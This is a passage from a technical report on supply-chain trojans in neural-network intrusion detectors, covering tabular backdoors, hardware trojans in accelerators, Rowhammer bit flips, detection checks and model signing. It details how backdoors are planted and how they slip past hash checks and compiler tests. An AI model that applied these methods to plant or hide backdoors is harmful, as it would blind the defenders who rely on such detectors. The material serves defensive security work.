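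| Compilation | The compiler, or the training if the compiler is honest | The compiled program, or the original weights | Images, text | None found |
| Quantisation | The training or the quantisation tool | The original weights, or only the quantised file | Images, text | None found |
| Code that runs on loading | The model file | Instructions or function names in the file | Keras and Skops files, among others | Doesn't depend on the type of data |

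Results from image models won't automatically carry over to tabular data. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, point out that each column of a table has its own range and meaning, that neighbouring columns have no special relationship, and that some columns exclude one another. For example, a flow can't use both TCP and UDP, whereas any pixel can take any colour.

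Their own experiments suggest that the tabular format itself does not prevent trojans. Changing one feature was enough for a success rate near 100% on datasets about forests, particle physics, loans and astronomy. Features whose values cluster tightly tended to make better triggers, which is consistent with the success of the TTL trigger. They also built triggers from the most common values of three features. Each value looks normal on its own, so a frequency table for single features would miss the unusual combination. However, they planted all these trojans through poisoned data, and none of the datasets contains network traffic. *CatBack* (2025), a later study of tabular data, lists altering code and editing weights as other ways to plant trojans but also uses poisoned data.

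To use the other routes against a detector, the attacker has to predict which feature values the trigger packets will produce. Chathoth and Lee could let the victim's feature extractor compute these values, but someone who edits finished weights has to know the extractor well enough to calculate them.

The scaling values also have to stay roughly the same. In the pathway example, the hidden node reacts only if the scaled trigger exceeds 5. The scaled TTL trigger reaches about 10 if 1% of flows show that variation, but only 3 if 10% do. If the buyer recalculated the scaling values on a network where 10% of flows show it, the node would not react. An attacker would therefore want to supply the scaling values with the model, which a model uploader can easily do.

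The network must also have spare nodes. Many detectors probably do, because designers often make them larger than necessary, but a very small one might become noticeably less accurate.

Altered loss code and edited weights seem the most likely to carry over to intrusion detection, because neither depends on the data being images. The trojan that appears even with a compiler that hasn't been tampered with seems the least likely, because it depends on differences of about one in a million. In a fully connected detector, every first-layer node adds up all the features, and most of those vary from flow to flow. The attacker would have to make the early nodes respond to almost nothing but the trigger, and the trigger would need exact values. Packet counts can be set exactly, but timing features can't, because the network adds small random delays.

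## Hardware: trojans in the chip that runs the detector

A detector with sound data, code and weights can still give wrong verdicts if the chip that runs it contains a trojan. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during its design or manufacture. Researchers have run such trojans on real chips, but apparently only with networks that classify images.

### Why some detectors run on special chips

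Many detectors don't need an accelerator, which is a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks quickly. A network with 1,000,000 flows a day averages about 12 per second, and the small detector that Høyheim and colleagues built needs roughly 10,500 multiplications per flow, which any ordinary processor can handle. An accelerator becomes useful when a detector has to judge every packet on a fast link, because a 100-gigabit link can carry almost 150 million of the smallest packets per second.

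A detector in a car must use little power and respond quickly. Most published in-vehicle detectors run on powerful graphics processors that handle messages in large batches, according to *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026), but a car has to check each message as it arrives. *Quantised Neural Network Accelerators for Low-Power IDS in Automotive Networks* (Khandelwal, Walsh and Shreejith, 2024) describes a detector that takes 0.12 milliseconds and uses 0.25 millijoules per message. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner can rearrange its circuits after manufacture. An FPGA consists largely of lookup tables, tiny memories that store one output for every combination of a few input bits.

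*LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) used these tables to build very fast detectors for the UNSW-NB15 data. In the medium-sized detector, each node reads up to seven two-bit values, or 14 bits, so it has at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible inputs. The software computes the node's output for each input and stores the results in a table. The finished circuit contains no weights and does no multiplication. It occupies 15,949 lookup tables, labels up to 471 million records per second, and is 91.3% accurate.

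These figures come from design tools and simulation, and cover only the labelling of finished records. A complete sensor would probably be slower because it has to turn packets into features first. The choice of unit also affects how fast a detector appears. *Reconfigurable Edge Hardware for Intelligent IDS* (2024) cites an earlier FPGA detector that handled 9.86 gigabits per second, but with packets of 1,500 bytes that is only about 820,000 packets per second.

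Detectors can be much smaller still. In *High Throughput Neural Network for Network Intrusion Detection on FPGAs*, Farooq, Ul Hassan and colleagues (2024) fitted a 57-node detector into 135 lookup tables, with 90.91% accuracy. Its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of benign records. At that rate, a network with a million benign flows a day would get about 110,000 false alerts daily, so such a detector could only serve as a first filter.

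### How a chip is made and where a trojan can enter

Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, but they rarely write the whole description themselves. They license ready-made blocks, known as IP cores, from other companies, and the accelerator may be one of these. Software then turns the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and other tools arrange the gates on the chip. A foundry, often in another country, manufactures the chip.

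An FPGA has no fixed function when it leaves the foundry. A configuration file called the bitstream later determines which circuit the chip implements, so the buyer depends on both the chip's maker and whoever produced the bitstream.

| Stage | Who could add a trojan | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer, the seller of a licensed block, or someone who intercepts the files | Every chip made from the design |
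| Conversion to gates | The maker of the design software, or someone who has tampered with it | Every circuit built with that copy of the software |
| Manufacture | The foundry | The batches it alters |
| FPGA configuration | Anyone who can build or replace the bitstream | Every device that loads it |

Encryption gives limited protection. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* (2024) that researchers have broken the standard scheme for encrypting licensed blocks, so an attacker could decrypt a block, alter it and encrypt it again. Protection for bitstreams exists but is hard to apply correctly. Someone with access to the bitstream could add a trojan years after the purchase, so the update channel of an FPGA-based sensor can also deliver changes to its hardware.

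The attacker's main difficulty is that a chip designer or foundry usually doesn't know which model the chip will run, and often the model doesn't exist yet. Researchers have avoided this problem by assuming the model is built into the chip, programming the trojan after the chip is in use, or assuming the attacker has access to both the model and the chip.

### Altering neurons in a built-in network

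In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) assume that the chip has one particular network wired into it. Someone in the supply chain, such as the foundry, can therefore read the architecture and all the weights, but doesn't have the training or test data.

The attacker picks a single input as the trigger and calculates how strongly each neuron in one layer affects the verdict on it. The trojan changes the outputs of the most influential neurons whenever the values from the previous layer closely match those that the trigger produces. Otherwise, the neurons work normally.

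On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two of 5,880, made the network misread the trigger every time. Clements and Lao's abstract gives 0.03% as the share needed to force a chosen answer, but their results table gives it for any wrong answer. Forcing a chosen wrong answer required changing 0.39% of the neurons, or about 23, and worked for 99% of triggers. Neither figure applies directly to a detector with two labels, because each flow has only one possible wrong answer.

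Clements and Lao simulated the attack only in software. Their percentages count the neurons whose outputs change but not the circuit that recognises the trigger. That circuit could be much larger, because it might have to compare the values of the previous layer's 15,680 neurons. The trigger is also one specific picture. To use this attack against a detector, an attacker would have to make every malicious flow produce nearly the same features, which is difficult when the network adds random delays.

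### A dormant trojan in a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues target the Vitis AI DPU, an accelerator sold by the FPGA maker Xilinx that can run many different models. One party first adds an inactive trojan to the accelerator's design. Once the device is in use, another party can extract the model, calculate a few replacement weights and load them into the trojan. Neither party needs to know the details of the other's work. Warnecke and colleagues consider the attack realistic for states and multinational companies.

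The trojan has little room for storage, so the attacker wants to replace as few weights as possible. In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for a change δ to the weights θ that minimises

Σ [ ℓ( f(x, θ + δ), y ) + ℓ( f(T(x), θ + δ), ỹ ) ] + λ · ‖δ‖₁.

The first two terms are a normal loss and a trojan loss, as in the altered training code. The last term adds up the sizes of all the changes, which pushes most of them to zero.

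Limiting only the number of changes sometimes led to just two or three, but they were large, which caused trouble when the network was quantised to 8 bits. Suppose all the weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Dividing this range into 255 steps gives a step of about 0.0016. If the attacker raises one weight to 2, the step becomes 0.0086, so nearly all the other weights round to different values. In the experiment, 43,739 weights changed, far too many for the trojan to store.

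This kind of accelerator can't hold a whole model, so the main processor sends it the weights in pieces from shared memory. The trojan compares the memory address of each piece with a stored list and, if there is a match, replaces the affected 16-byte lines as they arrive. The model file and the copy in memory don't change, so a hash check on either would pass.

Warnecke and colleagues ran the altered accelerator on a physical FPGA board with a network that recognises traffic signs. With 30 weights replaced, the network classified 78.15% of stop signs carrying the trigger as "right of way". Replacing more weights raised this to at most 83%. The published share of replaced weights, 0.069%, appears to refer to the roughly 44,000 weights in the network's last layer, since the whole network has many millions. Accuracy was about 94%, the same as for the clean network after quantisation, and the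 calculations took no longer.

The researchers loaded the replacement weights with a new bitstream. They didn't build or demonstrate a separate way to program the trojan, which an attacker would need on an ordinary chip because its circuits can't change after manufacture. The trojan relies on the weights staying at known addresses, so the researchers suggest shuffling the order in which the accelerator receives them. This would stop the trojan from working but wouldn't reveal it.

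### A trojan split between the model and the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack split between the model and the chip. The model only signals that the trigger is present, and the chip changes the answer.

In the earlier example of edited weights, the attacker connects the last node to a hidden node that reacts to the trigger. HAMLOCK replaces that connection with a small circuit on the chip, which reads the hidden node's output and changes the final score. Without that chip, the model gives the right answer even when the trigger is present. In tests on images, the model alone gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered inputs.

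The circuit can be simple because it doesn't need a neuron's exact value. With one signalling neuron, reading the sign bit may be enough. With three, the circuit reads the exponents, which give the rough size of the stored numbers, and acts only if all three exceed their thresholds. It then adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's label.

The attacker is a hardware vendor who receives the customer's model to put it on a chip and makes small edits to it in the process. Alternatively, the customer may download a model that already contains the edits. On the altered hardware, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with one neuron and 93–100% with three. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points. Amgain and colleagues estimated the circuit's size and power using design tools for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but they don't report building a chip.

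### What has run on a physical chip

A compromised compiler can also add a hardware trojan. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit. The modified tool leaves the network unchanged but adds a counter to the last layer's circuit. After a set number of inputs, the circuit begins to change the output scores.

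FINN's own check missed the trojan because it tests one input at a time and resets the circuit in between, so the counter never reaches the number that activates the trojan. In the experiment, the trojan started at the fifth input, and a test with ten inputs and no reset would have exposed it. An attacker could set the trojan to start after many more inputs.

| Design | Attacker | Test platform | Result | Extra circuitry |
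|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Someone in the supply chain of a chip with a built-in network | Software simulation | 99–100% in the fifth MNIST layer | Not measured |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Someone who alters the accelerator, and someone who later reaches the device | Physical FPGA board | 78.15% with 30 replaced weights | 0.24% |
| Amgain and colleagues | A hardware vendor who can also edit the model | Circuit from design tools, no chip built | 93–100% | Up to 0.10% in area and 3.39% in power |
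| Ahmed and colleagues | Someone who controls the FPGA compiler | Physical FPGA board | In the strongest version, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on digits | Up to 6.71% more lookup tables |

The results in the last row measure general damage after a count triggers the trojan, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above them. Ahmed and colleagues leave input-dependent triggers to future work, but *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) has already tested one on an FPGA board, in a different type of network that recognises card symbols. The trojan increased the number of lookup tables in the circuit from 44,704 to 44,766.

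### Memory faults such as Rowhammer

An attacker can also change a network's weights while it runs, without altering any circuit. In Rowhammer, the technique Tol and colleagues used, the attacker reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Earlier attacks of this kind had to flip at least about ten bits to plant a trojan, which is hard because only scattered cells are vulnerable. The attack in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needs to flip only one bit.

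Computers store a 32-bit weight as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, with the value

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

A weight of 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.5. Flipping the last bit of the exponent changes 126 to 127, which doubles the weight to 1.5. The new weight is larger than the other weights from the same neuron but hardly affects ordinary inputs. The attacker then searches for a trigger that raises the neuron's output, for example from 0.1 to 10. With that trigger, the enlarged weight contributes 15 to the attacker's label, more than any other label receives from that neuron.

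Li and colleagues flipped bits in two common types of memory, DDR3 and DDR4, and found 22,918 vulnerable cells on two machines. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images on average and reduced accuracy by 0.06%. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025), one flip was also enough to backdoor quantised networks, with an average success rate of 98.9%.

This attack isn't a supply-chain trojan, because every supplier may have delivered what it promised. The attacker has to know the weights and run a program on the same machine as the detector. On a sealed sensor that runs only the vendor's software, an outsider would first have to break in, and could then probably switch off the alerts instead. Reloading the weights from a clean file removes the change.

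A bit-flip attack becomes a supply-chain attack if a supplier takes part or passes the result on. Li and colleagues note that a flip near the end of training would be saved with the model and reach every customer. A vendor's update could also contain the program that flips the bits. Li and colleagues also describe a variant in which the attacker interferes with training so that a single flip will later make the model misclassify one particular input.

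*HASHTAG* (2021) uses hashes to detect changed weights while a network is running. This could catch a flipped bit, but not the trojan in the Vitis accelerator, which replaces weights only after they have left memory. A detector built entirely from lookup tables has no weights in main memory for Rowhammer to flip.

### What would differ for an intrusion detector

No published experiment appears to have tested a hardware trojan on intrusion data. The closest link is the technology that intrusion detectors share with hardware trojan research. Khandelwal and colleagues built their detector with FINN, and *On the RTL Implementation of FINN Matrix Vector Compute Unit* (2022) uses network intrusion detection as a worked example. *A Lightweight Multi-Attack CAN Intrusion Detection System on Hybrid FPGAs* (2024) and *Deep Learning-based Embedded Intrusion Detection System for Automotive CAN* (2024)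 both describe in-vehicle detectors that run on the accelerator Warnecke and colleagues altered. An attacker could therefore reuse much of the existing work but would have to find a trigger suited to network traffic.

The detector is much smaller than the card-symbol network. The 62 extra lookup tables that added 0.14% to that network's circuit would add 46% to the detector's 135 tables. A trojan in the detector wouldn't necessarily stand out, though, because it only has to force one answer, "benign", and recognising a fixed pattern of a dozen bits might take just a few tables. An attacker could also avoid adding any circuitry by changing some entries in the existing tables, choosing combinations that ordinary traffic never produces.

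A trigger may also be easier to recognise in traffic than in pictures. A patch in a picture can appear against many backgrounds, which is why HAMLOCK uses the model to detect it. An intrusion detector receives each feature in a fixed position, so a circuit can read the relevant values directly. If those values have been rescaled, a later change to the scaling could disable the trigger.

The most important difference arises when the same chip also processes the packets, because a trojan there can read data that never reaches the model. A flow-based model isn't given the payload, but a circuit that handles the whole packet could detect a secret word in it. Dropping TTL features or checking the training data for odd values wouldn't help against such a trojan.

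At 471 million records per second, a trojan set to activate after a trillion inputs would do so in about 35 minutes, so a long test at full speed could expose it. At 12 flows per second, reaching that count would take more than 2,600 years. An attacker who relies on a counter therefore needs some idea of the customer's traffic. Accidental activation matters less than in a traffic-sign classifier, because the trojan makes the detector output "benign", which is correct for nearly all flows anyway, so the attacker can use a fairly loose trigger.

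Finally, the attacker can send the input remotely, without having to place a physical trigger such as a sticker on a stop sign. A dormant trojan might receive its replacement weights through the traffic the detector inspects, which would make the second step of Warnecke's attack easier. Nobody seems to have shown this, and the attacker would still need a copy of the model.

### Checking the hardware

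| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted chip | A chip or design known to be clean | A trojan that is in both |
| Side-channel measurement | Precise measurements and usually a clean reference | Small or inactive circuits whose effect is lost in normal variation |
| Circuit inspection | The design files, or equipment to recover the circuit from the chip | Malicious logic that looks ordinary, and changes made after the inspected stage |
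| Same inputs on independent hardware | A second system and the exact model that the chip runs | Triggers absent from the inputs, and trojans in the model itself |

A trusted chip is useful if the foundry altered only some batches. If the trojan was already in the design, every chip has it. Warnecke and colleagues make the same point about formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit matches its specification. It achieves little if the malicious supplier carries out the proof. The owner of an FPGA can load the same bitstream onto a chip bought elsewhere, which tests the chip but not the bitstream.

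Side-channel measurement checks for a trojan's effect on power use or timing. Clements and Lao expect it to miss small trojans because chips of the same design already differ slightly. The published overheads are small; the trojan in the card-symbol network, for example, raised estimated power from 3.516 to 3.517 watts. Amgain and colleagues call their trojan undetectable but ran no hardware detection tests, so their claim is only plausible. Their circuit has a fixed size, so its share of the power depends on the chip. That share reached 3.39% on the most compact accelerator and could be higher on a very small detector chip, though on a large FPGA the other circuits might hide the trojan.

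Inspection is easiest with the original design code. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to find trojans in such code. It found 92.3% of the trojans in the researchers' own dataset, and 98.66% of its warnings were correct. The second figure depends on how common trojans are. If half the test designs contained one, the tool wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean designs. At that rate, if only one design in a thousand had a trojan, about one warning in fifteen would be correct.

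Without the code, an investigator has to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. For an FPGA, the investigator has to decode the bitstream instead. Warnecke and colleagues consider both infeasible in practice, because the investigator must still recognise a malicious function in an unfamiliar circuit. States may have the resources to do this, but not for large numbers of chips.

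A very small detector may be an exception. If each of the 57 nodes in the detector by Farooq and colleagues has at most 14 input bits, the network has at most 57 × 16,384, or about 934,000, table entries. A computer could quickly compare all of them with the trained model. The buyer could also look for counters or extra memory, which this kind of network doesn't need. These checks require the netlist and the trained model, and they don't cover the packet-processing circuits or prove that the device contains the circuit described in the files.

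Running the same inputs on independent hardware and comparing the outputs seems the most practical check for a buyer. It works well against HAMLOCK, because the model gives the right answer on any chip without the trojan. The comparison has to use the quantised model, because quantisation alone lowered accuracy by 3 points in the traffic-sign experiment, so comparing against the original model would produce many harmless disagreements. A detector made of lookup tables should match its software version exactly, so even one mismatch would be worth investigating.

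Tests before deployment will probably miss the trigger. In live use, however, the attacker has to send it, so the operator can recheck a random sample of real traffic. If the operator rechecks a share s of all flows and an attack uses m flows with the trigger, the chance of rechecking at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

With s = 1%, the chance of rechecking at least one of an attack's flows is about 10% for 10 flows and 95% for 300. An hour of password guessing could easily produce hundreds of flows, but a careful intruder might need only one. The second system should get its own copy of the packets, because a trojan that alters the features would otherwise mislead both systems. Something other than the suspect chip should choose the sample. On a network with only 12 flows per second, an ordinary server could recheck every flow, but it could then also run the detector without the accelerator.

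## Checking that a model file is the one its maker released

Comparing a chip's verdicts with those of an ordinary server only helps if the server runs the right model. Someone could have altered the file on a model hub, during the download or on the buyer's disk. A digital signature lets the buyer detect such changes and check who released the file.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the numbers in a file, catches accidental damage. But an attacker who raises one weight by 2 can lower another by 2, and the sum stays the same. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make this kind of compensation infeasible. SHA-256, a common choice, splits the file into blocks b₁, b₂, … and mixes each block with the result so far:

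hᵢ = c(hᵢ₋₁, bᵢ),

where c is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The last result is the hash, which has 256 bits however large the file is. That allows about 10⁷⁷ different values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of hitting the right one by trial and error.

A hash only helps if it comes from a trustworthy source, because someone who can replace a model on a website can also replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature solves this with two linked keys. The maker signs the file with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

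In RSA, a classic signature scheme, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key the number 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the maker computes

4⁷ mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The buyer computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the file's hash. If someone has altered the file and its hash is now 5, the check fails. Forging a signature requires the private 7, which is easy to work out here because 33 is just 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits to make this much harder. Elliptic-curve signatures, which are also common, rely on different mathematics, but the two keys have the same roles.

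The buyer still has to know that the public key belongs to the maker. A certificate authority checks the maker's name and then issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that links the public key to that name for a limited period. The buyer only needs to have the authority's own public key in advance.

### Signing and verifying a model

A model usually consists of several files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore developed a signature format that covers them all at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and a free tool implements it. The maker's side works like this:

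1. The tool hashes every file in the model's directory, by default with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file. The model files themselves don't change.

The buyer needs a verification policy, which is a set of rules for which signatures to accept. Sigstore's *Threat Model* lists questions that such a policy should answer, including who may sign which files, which login providers may vouch for the signer, and how to handle revoked keys. Verification then has three steps:

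1. Check that the signer is one that the policy allows.
2. Check the signature on the manifest.
3. Hash the local files again and compare the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the verification fail.

The policy can add other rules, such as refusing files in the unsafe pickle format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that makers sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. A second signature at publication shows that the maker intended to release the model.

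### Short-lived keys and a public log

A thief who steals a private key that stays in use for years can sign files with it until the owner notices. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that runs a public signing service, avoids this risk by using a new key for each signature. The signer's software creates a key pair in memory, and the signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that links the signer's account to the public key. After signing, the software discards the private key.

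The software also sends the hash, signature and certificate to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp. The certificate soon expires, but the timestamp lets a buyer confirm later that the file was signed while the certificate was valid.

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, built by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. If four entries have hashes A, B, C and D, the root is h(h(A, B), h(C, D)). To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies only D and h(A, B), which the buyer combines with C to recompute the root. With a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. Deleting or altering an old entry would change the root, so anyone who keeps earlier roots can detect it.

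Sigstore's public log makes it harder to misuse a vendor's account in secret. Suppose an attacker takes over the account and signs a trojaned detector for one customer. Without a log, that customer might be the only outsider ever to see the signature. Buyers who use Sigstore reject signatures that aren't in the log, so the attacker has to leave a public record under the vendor's name.

However, someone has to look for such records. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves it to users to watch for certificates issued in their name, and warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if nobody monitors the logs. The log entry contains only the model's hash, so it can reveal an unexpected signature but not what is wrong with the model. By the time the vendor notices, the attacker may already have used the trigger.

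### A worked example with a detector bundle

Suppose a vendor releases a detector as five files: the weights, the list of features in their correct order, the scaling values, the alert threshold, and a label map that translates the network's output numbers into names such as "benign". An attacker who can change files on the buyer's disk has several options:

| Change | Effect | All five files in one signed manifest | Only the weights signed |
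|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned weights | Attacks with the trigger pass | Caught | Caught |
| Two features swapped in the list | The network applies its weights to the wrong values | Caught | Missed |
| One scaling value reduced | A harmless feature can become a trigger | Caught | Missed |
| Threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.995 | An attack that scores 0.993 raises no alert | Caught | Missed |
| "Password guessing" renamed "benign" in the label map | All password guessing passes | Caught | Missed |
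| All files replaced with a bundle that the attacker signed | Whatever the attacker wants | Caught if the policy names the vendor as signer | Caught if the policy names the vendor as signer |
| All files replaced with an older release from the vendor | Old weaknesses return | Missed | Missed |

The change to the scaling values is probably the hardest to notice by testing. Suppose a clean detector gives the TTL feature a weight of −0.1. In the earlier attack flow with s = 5, the TTL trigger reaches the network as a value of about 10, so it lowers the sum from 5 to 4. The score is still 0.98, which raises an alert.

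Now the attacker divides the feature's stored standard deviation by ten. The trigger's scaled value becomes 100, the sum falls to −5, and the detector passes the attack with a score of 0.007. For flows without the trigger, the scaled value moves from about −0.1 to −1, which changes their sum by less than 0.1. The detector now contains a trojan, although its weights are exactly the ones the vendor released. An attacker would have to calculate the change more carefully for a real network, but checking a signature on the weights alone could not detect it.

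Signing each of the five files separately wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker could combine the new weights with last year's scaling values and every signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a single manifest partly to avoid such mismatches.

Even a single manifest covers only the files in the model's directory. If the sensor keeps its threshold in a settings database, a change there goes unnoticed. According to Sigstore's documentation for *model_signing.hashing*, the signing tool also ignores files related to the version-control system Git by default and lets users exclude others. The buyer should therefore check once that the manifest lists every file the detector loads. The feature extractor and software libraries need their own signatures, and so does any converted copy of the model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points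 out that a signature on the original weights doesn't cover a quantised version.

### Checking large models and datasets as they load

Ideally, the buyer would verify the model every time it loads, but hashing a large model takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the graphics processor once the model is in that processor's memory.

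Sentry divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many at once. It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, like the one in Sigstore's log. A model's layers are usually scattered across the graphics processor's memory. Copying them into one place would double the memory needed, so the best version of Sentry uses a lookup table to find and hash each layer where it is. For GPT2-XL, which occupies 8,623 MB, this takes 54 MB of extra memory.

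This version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a standard Sigstore-style check on the main processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, which is slow on ordinary processors and isn't supported by the OpenSSF tool. With SHA-256, the tool's default, this version was at most about 30 times as fast on the same graphics card. The standard check in these tests hashed one block after another. The OpenSSF tool can hash parts of a large file in parallel, so the advantage over a well-configured ordinary check is probably smaller.

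Datasets are harder to check because training programs shuffle the examples and often mix several sources. Sentry hashes each example and adds up the hashes for each source, discarding overflow. The order of the examples doesn't affect the total, so Sentry can compare it with the total that the data provider signed. Checking the data was up to 180 times as fast as on the main processor, and loading and preparing data overall was up to 27 times as fast for images and 10 times as fast for text.

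The total is complete only after the model has trained on every example, so if the check fails, the buyer has to discard the model. Adding hashes also lets an attacker search for several altered examples whose effects on the total cancel out, so the total has to be much longer than an ordinary hash. Gan and Ghodsi use 64 bytes, which may be too short.

Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's graphics processors and assumes that the verifying computer is secure. It would catch changes made to a model on the hub, in transit or on disk, but not a bit flipped after the check or a chip that replaces weights while the model runs. Most detectors in this report don't need Sentry, because an ordinary processor can hash them quickly. At the speed reported for GPT2-XL, hashing a detector with 10,500 weights would take about a tenth of a millisecond. Sentry could be useful for someone who trains a detector on a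 very large collection of traffic or runs one of the bigger transformer-based models.

### Who signs models today

Among the large publishers, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that every NVIDIA model in the NGC catalogue has carried an OpenSSF signature since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, among the hubs that have integrated the signature format. IBM signs its Granite models, though IBM's *Signature verification* calls this an experimental feature. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the signing tool alpha, an early stage of development.

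Customers may not check the signatures in the catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users have to verify the signature themselves. They need to find the right version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run the signing tool.

Few ordinary software packages are signed. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement by Zahan and colleagues in which at most 0.5% of packages on PyPI and npm, the main repository for JavaScript, had signed releases. It also cites an estimate that about a quarter of publicly reported supply-chain attacks between 2010 and 2021 exploited missing or faulty signatures. These figures predate the OpenSSF format and don't measure how many models are signed now. None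 of the publishers above supplies intrusion detectors, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor signs its models and whether the sensor checks the signatures.

### How signature checks fail

Every check passes if the maker signs a trojaned model, whether knowingly, as Bachl's malicious vendor could, or unknowingly, after training on a poisoned dataset. The signature still helps afterwards because it links the trojaned file to the vendor, who can't easily claim that someone else swapped it. Customers can also use the manifest to find out which of them received the same file.

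Short-lived keys prevent the theft of a signing key, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account can still get a genuine certificate from Sigstore. Sigstore recommends a second login factor but can't check whether signers use one. Attackers can also abuse an automated build, as happened with Ultralytics. If the project had signed its releases and users had accepted only signatures from its automated build, they would have rejected the malicious versions published with the old access token but still accepted those that came through the build itself.

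A more basic mistake is to check that a file is signed without checking who signed it. Sigstore warns that such a check would accept a signature from evil@hacker.com as well as one from the real maker. The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face could have carried a valid signature from its uploader. The buyer has to pin the identity, which means deciding in advance which signer to accept.

The signer's identity should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls that page could change both the model file and the identity listed there. IBM publishes its signer's address on its documentation site. NVIDIA's users are instructed to download the certificate from the company's NGC service, which also supplies the models and signatures, so an attacker who fully controlled that service could replace all three. A buyer can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the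 certificate and investigating any unexpected change.

Suppose a vendor finds a trojan in version 4 of its detector and publishes version 5. The signature on version 4 remains valid, so an attacker who controls a download server can keep offering that version as the latest. The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software securely, prevents this with signed information about which versions are current. More simply, the sensor can refuse any version older than the installed one. Operators who need to roll back after a bad update should then have to approve the older version explicitly.

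Many signatures probably go unchecked because the signing tool leaves enforcement to the user. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers. The add-on verifies a model before a program starts and blocks the program if the check fails. It is an early version and acts only on programs that carry a particular label, so a program starts without any check if someone forgets the label.

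The add-on also checks the files only once, before the program opens them. Anyone who can write to the same storage could swap the weights between the check and the loading, or later if the program reloads them. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises verifying immediately before loading. For a small detector, it's safer still to read the files into memory once, verify that copy and load the model from it. Read-only storage also helps if an attacker can't change the permissions.

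### Do secure registries make signatures unnecessary?

Some people argue that effort is better spent securing the large registries, such as PyPI and Hugging Face, than signing files. A registry can require strong logins, record every upload and deliver files over encrypted connections. These measures protect all its users at once, whereas signing works only if thousands of makers sign correctly and their users verify the signatures. If the registry is trustworthy, its checksum should be enough to detect a damaged or altered download.

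Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, agree that signing can be redundant when a user downloads a file directly from a well-secured registry. But the registry's protections end when the file leaves it. Companies often download through a mirror or an internal cache, other people re-host files, and isolated networks receive them on removable media. Each route adds a party that could alter the file or supply an outdated one. A signature stays with the file, so the last recipient can still check who made it.

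They also doubt that registries are as secure as the argument requires. Attackers broke into RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, in 2013, and in 2016 its developers found a flaw that could have let someone replace certain packages.

The reply about redistribution is convincing, though the paper does not measure how many attacks signatures would have stopped. Several of the package attacks described earlier began with stolen publishing access or a compromised build, and signatures might not have prevented those. Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, who disagreed about how important signing is.

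The case for signatures is stronger for intrusion detection than for most software, because datasets and models often reach users indirectly. If the university behind NSL-KDD had signed the original files, for example, anyone could check an unofficial copy without trusting its host. Sensors on isolated industrial or military networks can't contact a registry when an update arrives on a USB stick. They can verify the update's signature offline if they already hold the vendor's public key, but they may not learn that the vendor has since revoked that key.

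## Checking how the model was made: records of data, code, conversion and hardware

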